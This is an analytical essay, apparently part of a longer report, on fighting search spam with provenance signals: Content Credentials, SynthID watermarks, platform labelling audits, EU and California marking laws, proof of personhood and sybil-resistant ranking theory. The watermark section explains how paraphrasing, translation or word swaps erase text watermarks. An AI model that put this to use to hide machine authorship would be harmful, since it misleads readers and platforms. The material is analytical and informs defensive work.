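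Google offered changes in May 2026, and three months later it replaced the penalties with separate ranking in the European Economic Area. Under separate ranking, casino pages compete with other casino pages. Like ignoring bad links, this is fairer in principle than a penalty, because the section loses only the ranking advantage it got from the rest of the site.

The weakness is delay, because Google says that separation isn't automatic and that a separated section doesn't lose the host's ranking signals immediately. If a casino earns $10,000 a month from a newspaper's standing and separation takes three months, it makes $30,000, less the rent for the space, and can then approach another newspaper. Britain is outside the area, so researchers could compare the two regimes by running the same English searches from London and Dublin.

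The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor whether the new policy complied with the law. The Commission had hoped to finish its inquiry within 12 months, but did not announce a formal end to the case in August. The Next Web points out that the concession covers only penalties that staff impose. Publishers still have no say over the automatic systems that do most of the ranking.

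### Content Credentials

Site reputation gives a ranker evidence about a publisher over years, while Content Credentials describe the history of one file. The credentials follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

A camera, editing program or AI generator creates a record called a manifest. The manifest contains a fingerprint of the file's contents and statements about the file, such as which device took it or whether a model generated it. The tool signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. To check the file, software recomputes the fingerprint, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formats: CBOR for the statements, JUMBF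 for the container, COSE for the signature and X.509 for the certificate. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to produce these manifests.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the protected parts haven't changed, but not that the picture is truthful. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen displaying an AI-generated image, and the camera will produce an accurate record that it took the photograph.

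The system also fails to meet its own security goals, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). In one case, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

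The team could also replace a file's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They were able to change the location in a Google Pixel photograph because the phone stored it in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later without any change to the file, apparently because its certificate had expired.

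Engineers can repair these faults, and Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. But engineers can't stop people from deleting the record. Taking a screenshot or re-encoding the file removes it, as do most uploads. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that removal would hinder cheats only if platforms treated a missing record as suspicious. Nearly every honest picture would then need a record too, including photographs from old phones and from people who have good reasons not to identify their device.

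Spammers will delete a provenance record that identifies an AI generator if it lowers their ranking. If a ranker instead rewards proof that a camera took a picture, spammers have to forge or misuse a signature to get the reward. Rewards are therefore harder to cheat than penalties, but they favour people with newer equipment.

### Watermarks in images and text

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform deletes the record attached to a file. Google's SynthID slightly changes the pixels of an image or the waveform of a recording in ways that people can't perceive but a trained detector can.

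Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID changes how the model chooses words. In a simplified version, a secret key gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The model draws two candidate words in its usual way and keeps the one with the higher score. In ordinary text, half the words score 1. In marked text, three-quarters do, as long as the model has a real choice at every step:

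**chance that the chosen word scores 1 = 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4**

For a 200-word text, a detector with the key should compute a total of about 100, give or take 7, if the text is unmarked, and about 150 if it is marked. That gap is far too large to be chance. The real system runs a longer tournament between more candidates. Google's researchers tested it on about 20 million Gemini responses and reported in 2024 that users rated the marked and unmarked answers about equally.

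The mark is weaker when the model has few words to choose from. If only one word can sensibly come next at half of the steps, the expected total falls to about 125. Short factual answers may therefore carry almost no mark. Editing can also remove the mark. In the published design, each word's scores depend on the four words before it, so replacing every fifth word could reset all the scores to chance. Rewording or translating the page with a second model has the same effect and takes less effort.

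A watermark also works only if whoever runs the model applies it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can turn watermarking off. If a detector finds no SynthID watermark, a person may have written the page, another company's model may have written it, or a spammer may have run a watermarked article through a paraphraser.

Outsiders have trouble checking for many companies' marks. In August 2026 the online publication Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled five of the six.

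### How often platforms keep and show the marks

Auditors have tested labels by creating AI images and videos and posting them with ordinary accounts.

| Audit | What it uploaded | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos for five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% of images on Instagram |
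| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora with its Content Credentials intact. All eight platforms deleted the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

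In March 2026 Indicator found improvement everywhere except Instagram. Failures remained partly because companies used different formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator marked images with an IPTC field instead of Content Credentials. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. It used ten generators, each prompted for a realistic person walking down a street. Instagram did far better than in the March audit, but it's uncertain how much it improved, because the two audits used different tools and the newer one made only 17 uploads there. Oddly, YouTube labelled a Luma video that had only a visible mark, yet missed OpenAI and Grok videos that had valid credentials.

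The team then downloaded the files they could. The platforms had removed most of the attached records, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read had survived. TikTok consistently added new credentials based on its own labels. The watermarks' survival is good evidence for using them alongside attached records, though the sample was small and nobody had tried to disguise the files.

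Labels are scarcer on posts other people made. Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated 500 posts by hand and found 43 deepfakes among those they collected with keywords such as "flood" and "war". Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's label. The true share may be lower, because the annotators counted only fakes they could recognise.

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is a photograph, although a label is useful evidence of how someone made it. Suppose a platform receives 100 AI-generated pictures and 100 photographs, and labels 61% of the AI pictures, the average rate in the September test, and none of the photographs. Of the 139 unlabelled pictures, 39 (28%) are AI-generated. If the platform labels only 33% of the AI pictures, 40% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated.

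### Marking laws in Europe and California

Governments have begun to require these marks. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose it visibly. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which will cover many social media users.

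The European rules cover text, but with exceptions that matter for search spam. A provider doesn't have to mark the output of a tool that only helps with standard editing, which protects a plumber who uses one to tidy up a page about boilers. A publisher has to disclose AI-written text about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A content farm could try to use this exception by naming an editor who approves hundreds of articles a day.

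California's law doesn't apply to text at all. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out its timetable:

| Date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and provide a free detector |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and show it to users |
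| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users include provenance data in what they capture |

Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation. According to CalMatters, platforms will also break the law if they knowingly strip standard provenance data from uploads after the January 2027 date. Another bill, AB 2713, was still pending in August, but the legislation tracker GovBuddy now lists it as chaptered, meaning it has become law. Its text extends the ban to downloads, but only "to the extent technically feasible".

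The definition of a platform may matter most for rankers. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* describes an amendment that counts stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users as large online platforms. Those engines will have to read the marks to display them, so the data will also be available to their ranking systems. The law does not require them to rank marked pictures lower or unmarked ones higher.

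### Which rankers use provenance signals

Mail services openly use authenticated domains to filter spam, and Google uses site reputation and links to rank web pages. It is much less clear whether anyone ranks content by its credentials or watermark. *AI Watermarking* (2026) notes that Google has said it will use C2PA data to label AI-generated images in its search results, but this is a plan to label images, not to rank them. Google also said in 2024 that it had begun using the data in its advertising systems to help enforce its ad policies. No major search engine has announced that it will rank a page higher because its images have valid credentials.

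Platforms may use the data without saying so. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for "internal purposes". Instagram's reports to a public EU database also hint at this. Between January 2025 and September 2026, about 9% of its moderation decisions concerned content that it had tagged as synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those cases it removed or demoted the content. The reports don't show whether a mark, a classifier or a complaint led to the decision, and the content may have broken other rules.

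Several feeds now restrict AI-generated content regardless of its purpose. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026, and that LinkedIn uses classifiers to show fewer posts it considers AI slop. If those platforms rely on provenance marks, the rules will mostly catch people who don't remove the marks. Spotify avoided that problem by promising not to rank a song lower because its credits disclose AI use.

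### Proof of personhood

None of these signals limits how many accounts one person can run. Proof of personhood would. An issuer examines each applicant and grants no more than one credential per person, and a platform then allows one account per credential. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described how this could work without revealing anyone's name. The applicant's device holds a secret number and computes a separate pseudonym for each site:

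**pseudonym = scramble(secret number, name of the site)**

The scrambling always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can recover the secret from the result. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that its secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one. A site can therefore recognise someone who tries to register twice, but two sites that compare their lists can't tell which users they share.

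The issuer still needs a way to recognise people it has already examined. A government can use its identity records. World, which Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Other proposals have people vouch for each other, or attend events held at the same time in different places, since nobody can attend two at once.

Iris scans provoke the strongest privacy objections. People can't change their eyes the way they can change a stolen password. The company also paid many of them in cryptocurrency, which makes the consent of people who needed the money questionable. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting scans in March 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in 2025. World says that it deletes the images and stores only encrypted fragments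 of the codes derived from them.

Better cryptography resolves some of these objections but not all. If most websites required a credential, an issuer could shut someone out of public life by refusing or revoking it. Refugees and others without documents might never get one from a government. A dissident has to trust that the issuer and the sites built the system as described, because a flaw could link every pseudonym to a name.

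South Korea tried a much cruder version in 2007, when a law began requiring its largest websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the Constitutional Court struck down the law a year later.

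Spammers can also buy credentials registered to real people. In 2023, Chinese traders were reportedly selling World credentials for $30 or less, registered by scanning the eyes of people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The Chinese GEO network's accounts on Bilibili averaged 62 pieces each in 2025, so a $30 credential for each account would have added around 48 cents to the cost of a piece. That is many times the price of machine-written text, but a client selling bicycles could afford it. The network was already operating in China, where the law requires platforms to verify the real identity of people who publish on them.

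## Provenance signals compared with quality classifiers

A spammer will buy a $30 credential if he expects the account behind it to earn more than $30. He will likewise rewrite a page to satisfy a quality classifier if he expects the rewrite to earn more than it costs. One way to compare the two kinds of signal is therefore by how much each costs to fake and who else has to pay.

### When it pays to game a classifier

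Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game with two moves. The defender publishes a classifier, and each author then decides whether to change the features it measures. An author makes the change when

**gain from passing > cost of moving the features past the threshold**

Their opening example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents respond by buying books that nobody will read. The defender aims to classify people as they were before they reacted, so the model treats every change as gaming, even a real improvement.

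Suppose a classifier scores pages from 0 to 100, and pages that score above 60 without gaming are worth showing, so the threshold is set at 60. Passing is worth $20 to an author, and raising the score by one point takes $1 of an editor's time. An author whose page scores 45 spends $15 to pass and comes out $5 ahead. Every page that starts between 40 and 60 gets in this way.

The defender can allow for this by raising the threshold to 80. The page at 45 would now need $35 of editing, so its author gives up, while a page at 61 needs $19, which its author pays. Only pages that originally scored above 60 get in.

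This remedy fails when editing is cheap. If editing costs 50 cents a point, the defender needs a threshold of 100, and if it costs less, no threshold on the scale is high enough. If a language model can raise scores for 10 cents a point, a page that starts at zero can reach 100 for $10, half of what passing is worth.

Some features of spam stay hard to change even when text becomes easy to produce. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the post. Their classifier beat a standard one in tests with even a small amount of gaming, although they had only a rough estimate of how hard each feature was for spammers to change. A paid article aimed at an AI assistant gives a classifier fewer such features to detect, because it needs only the client's name, not a link.

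The theory also depends on simple costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best possible classifier when each state has its own cost and an author who changes state bears only the difference, as with books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the best classifier is then always a single threshold, and calls the assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues showed that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a local optimum, a classifier that small changes can't improve, is hard to find.

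The higher threshold also raises costs for honest authors. In the example, an author whose good page scores 65 has to spend $15 to make it look better than it is. If the author writes in a second language and each point costs $2, passing takes $30 and isn't worth it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens this cost gap between disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

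### The price of a trusted identity

To fake a provenance signal, a spammer needs an identity that the ranker already trusts. The condition becomes

**income before the ranker stops trusting the identity > cost of forging, buying or stealing it**

If an old domain with good links costs $2,000, the shop selling fake Chanel bags, at about 99 cents a visit, would recover that in less than two days. An article site that earns one cent a visit would need 200,000 visits to break even before the ranker detected the change of owner. A provenance signal can therefore drive out the article site but have little effect on the shop.

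The main reason to expect provenance signals to last longer than quality classifiers is that better language models don't directly lower the price of an old domain. Also, a prompt that gets one page past a classifier will probably work for the next thousand, whereas a domain is worth little to the spammer who bought it once the ranker discounts it.

Spammers will use the identity that is easiest to obtain and still works. If a ranker gives a named author as much credit as an established domain, spammers only have to invent a name to get that credit.

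### Why someone has to choose whom to trust

Inventing identities is so cheap that it limits what any reputation rule can do. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied rules that calculate reputations from a network of endorsements, such as links. They proved that no symmetric rule can resist false identities. A rule is symmetric if it considers only the pattern of endorsements and not who anyone is, so that swapping two participants' places would also swap their scores. The original PageRank is symmetric. (A rule that gives everyone the same score is an exception, but it can't rank anything.)

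Suppose a spammer copies the entire web, page by page and link by link. The links around the copy of a newspaper's front page form the same pattern as those around the original, so a symmetric ranking rule, which ignores which sites are trusted, has to give both pages the same score. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to show that under any symmetric rule, a spammer can capture at least half of the total score without a link from anyone else.

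In practice, nobody has to copy the whole web. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, where one extra identity is enough to break any symmetric rule.

The theorem doesn't measure how much the spammer gains, though. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, call its standard very strong, because a rule fails if anyone can improve their rank at all. They propose limiting the damage by scoring each page on the chance that PageRank's imaginary surfer reaches it before making a random jump. A page can't raise this score with its own links, as a link farm's target can under PageRank, because the surfer must reach the page before following them. False pages still help the spammer if random jumps can land on them.

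Rules anchored in chosen sites escape the theorem because they don't treat everyone alike. The spammer's copy of the web contains no trusted sites, only imitations of them, so no trust flows into it. To get any, the spammer has to acquire a real page that already has some. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* proves a limit on what that page can yield when the surfer always jumps back to a trusted site:

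**spammer's total score ≤ (score of the acquired pages) / (chance of a jump at each step)**

If the chance of a jump is the usual 15%, a spammer who hacks a site holding 0.1% of the total score can end up with at most about 0.67% of it, however many false pages they add.

Having anchors isn't always enough. Loiseau describes one anchored rule under which false identities can't raise a participant's score but can still improve their rank, so they must be able to lower someone else's score. At the other extreme, an engine that ranked only its trusted sites would keep out spammers, but also most of the web. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that a form of PageRank they say Google has used avoids both problems if a surfer following links would get around the web quickly. It scores each page from several trusted starting points and uses the lowest score, so a spammer gains little by being close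 to one of them.

Choosing the anchors therefore means deciding whom to believe, and no neutral formula can make that decision. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be generalisable, work without trust and resist false identities all at once. A search company's choice of anchors also affects which businesses survive, so disputes like the one between Google and European publishers are likely to recur.

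If a trusted site has only three outgoing links, each page it links to receives a large share of its trust. The theory suggests that a search engine should watch those pages closely, even if hardly anyone visits them, because a spammer would pay a lot for them. The proofs assume that spammers can't acquire the anchors, so somebody has to keep checking the list of anchors for changes of ownership.

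### What newcomers pay

When identities are easy to create, a spammer can also abandon one and start another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later claimed in another group to be dying of AIDS.

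In their model, people meet in random pairs. If both behave well, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but new names are free. If newcomers got full trust, a player could gain 2 every round by cheating under a new name each time.

The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. They have to behave well while established players sometimes cheat them, so that starting again costs more than cheating gains. If a share a of the players leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the average gain per round falls from 1 to

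**1 − a/(2 − a)**

This is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. As long as new names are free, honest newcomers must face some distrust, and the loss to everyone grows with the number of newcomers.

The proof doesn't apply directly to a ranker, which can inspect newcomers and enforce rules centrally, but the incentive is the same. Suppose a new account can make $50 from spam before a platform closes it. To remove that profit, the platform has to impose a cost of at least $50 on every new account. If it does so by withholding visitors, an honest blogger who would have earned $5 a month has to wait ten months for visitors.

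Waiting may even hurt the blogger more than the spammer, who can open 1,000 accounts and let them all age at once. An entry fee is harder to avoid, but Friedman and Resnick show it can exclude poor people and still be too low to deter rich ones. They proposed an early form of proof of personhood instead. In their model, giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community restores full trust, as long as people can't buy each other's pseudonyms.

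### The two signals side by side

| | Quality classifier | Provenance signal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anything a ranker can read | Sources with a record, or files that still carry a mark |
| Cost to fake | A few cents for a rewrite | Nothing for a byline, a few dollars for a new domain, much more for a trusted one |
| How it decays | Gradually, as spammers learn what passes | Suddenly, when a domain or account changes hands |
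| Newcomers and anonymous authors | Can pass on the first day, unless the classifier misjudges them | Start with little or no trust |
| Truth | A fluent falsehood can pass | A known source can be wrong |

Neither provenance signals nor quality classifiers measure whether a claim is true. A magazine may deserve its reputation for reporting and still recommend air purifiers that nobody there has tested. An anonymous patient may describe a drug's side effects accurately, and may have good reason not to give a name. Provenance at least identifies someone who can correct a mistake, though that person loses something by repeating it only if the ranker detects it.

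It is also hard to decide how long a ranker should penalize a bad source. In *Mitigating Spam Using Spatio-Temporal Reputation*, West, Aviv and Chang found that 25% of internet addresses blacklisted for sending spam were listed again within ten days. Treating an address as clean as soon as it leaves the list therefore discards useful evidence, but penalizing it forever would punish whoever gets the address next.

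### The case for classifiers

The best argument for quality classifiers is that provenance signals are least informative for the pages that are hardest to rank. TrustRank, for example, can't distinguish good sites from bad ones if nobody links to them. A classifier can score their pages on the day they appear. It could also shorten the time new sites wait to be trusted, by picking out promising pages to show to a small audience.

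A classifier can also detect the generic articles on a site like The Hairpin soon after the site is sold. A ranker that relied only on provenance would keep rating the site as trustworthy until enough people complained or removed their links.

Another advantage of quality classifiers is that they can be retrained. Once engineers have labelled examples of a new kind of spam, one update can change how the classifier scores every page in the index. The engineers don't need to know how much money or effort each author must spend to game the classifier. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) models a learner that publishes a classifier, observes how an author responds, and adjusts it before the next author arrives. It compares the learner's losses with those of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, accounting for how authors would have responded to that classifier.

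That benchmark also shows the limit of retraining. If rewriting is so cheap that every fixed classifier fails, as in the ten-cent example, matching the best of them achieves little. Retraining can still help by making spammers start again, particularly if the defender can update faster than spammers can find out what passes. But classifiers can get worse quickly, as He and Govindan's did when Wix overhauled its website builder.

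### Both signals on the same data

Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006) made the clearest direct comparison in *Know your Neighbors*. They used a crawl of 77.9 million British web pages on about 11,400 hosts (a host is roughly one site). Volunteers had labelled many of the hosts as normal or spam. The researchers trained decision trees on 140 features of each host's links, such as its PageRank and its distance from trusted sites, and 96 features of its content, most of them based on those Ntoulas and colleagues had used. The F-measure in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

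| What the classifier used | Spam hosts caught | Normal hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% | 0.659 |
| Content only | 64.9% | 3.7% | 0.683 |
| Both | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |
| Both, plus predictions for linked hosts | 88.4% | 6.3% | 0.763 |

Link features caught more spam than content features but wrongly flagged more normal hosts. Adding content features to link features reduced the number of normal hosts wrongly flagged from 90 to 57 per 1,000, while catching almost as much spam. Many link features only loosely measure provenance, because spammers control their own outgoing links. The ratio of TrustRank to PageRank is closer to a pure provenance signal. It separated spam from normal hosts well, but wrongly flagged around 25% of the normal ones when used alone.

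For the last row, the team classified every host, averaged the predictions for the hosts each one exchanged links with, and gave the classifier that average as an extra feature. They did this twice. It worked because spam hosts mostly get their links from other spam hosts. The method passes judgements about content along the links, so a host can look suspicious because the hosts it exchanges links with do. A rival could therefore harm an honest site by aiming spam links at it.

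The team also used provenance to label some of the data, counting 3,106 hosts as normal without inspecting them because they were on restricted domains such as those for British universities, government and police. Such sites attract reputable links, which may have made the link features look better than they would on ordinary business sites.

Content and link signals both did much worse than in earlier tests. Essentially the same content method scored 0.683 here, down from 0.877 for Ntoulas and colleagues, and link features scored 0.659, down from 0.879 on an older British collection. Average word length had separated spam from normal pages well in the earlier content study, but here it hardly differed between them. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the spam in their collection looked much more like normal content. Differences between the collections may explain some of the drop, but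 the drop is still a reason not to assume that only content signals decay.

In e-mail, source signals have worked well without content analysis. Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, estimated a sender's reputation from how messages travelled across the network, without reading them. They did this partly because customised messages were easy to generate, long before chatbots. Georgia Tech's *A Better Way to Shoot Down Spam* (2009) reports that the system was as accurate as traditional filters and put less strain on the network. The university was describing its own researchers' work, but the result is plausible because a spammer who rewrites a message still has to send it from somewhere.

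One source signal can also catch spam that another misses. *Mitigating Spam Using Spatio-Temporal Reputation* describes a system that judges an address partly by the past behaviour of others in the same block. It caught up to half of the spam that blacklists missed, and together they caught 93% on average. The system can score more than 500,000 messages an hour, and the paper suggests running it before any content analysis. That order should suit web search too, since a quick check of the source would leave fewer pages for a slower classifier to process. However, an honest newcomer in a bad block starts with its neighbours' reputation.

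Social networks have tried using anchored trust to find fake accounts. Tuenti, a Spanish network, used a method that spreads trust from known real users through their friendships and ranks accounts by how little trust reaches them. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension, while only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that staff inspected were fake. This comparison favors the method because it sets only the most suspicious accounts in the ranking against everything users reported. The difference is still large, and it is consistent with how account patterns exposed the Chinese GEO network.

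Later systems combined the friendship network with other information about accounts. Researchers examined several of these systems, found weaknesses in each, and designed five attacks. The attacks relied on many real people accepting friend requests from strangers, which gives a fake account the links it needs to receive trust.
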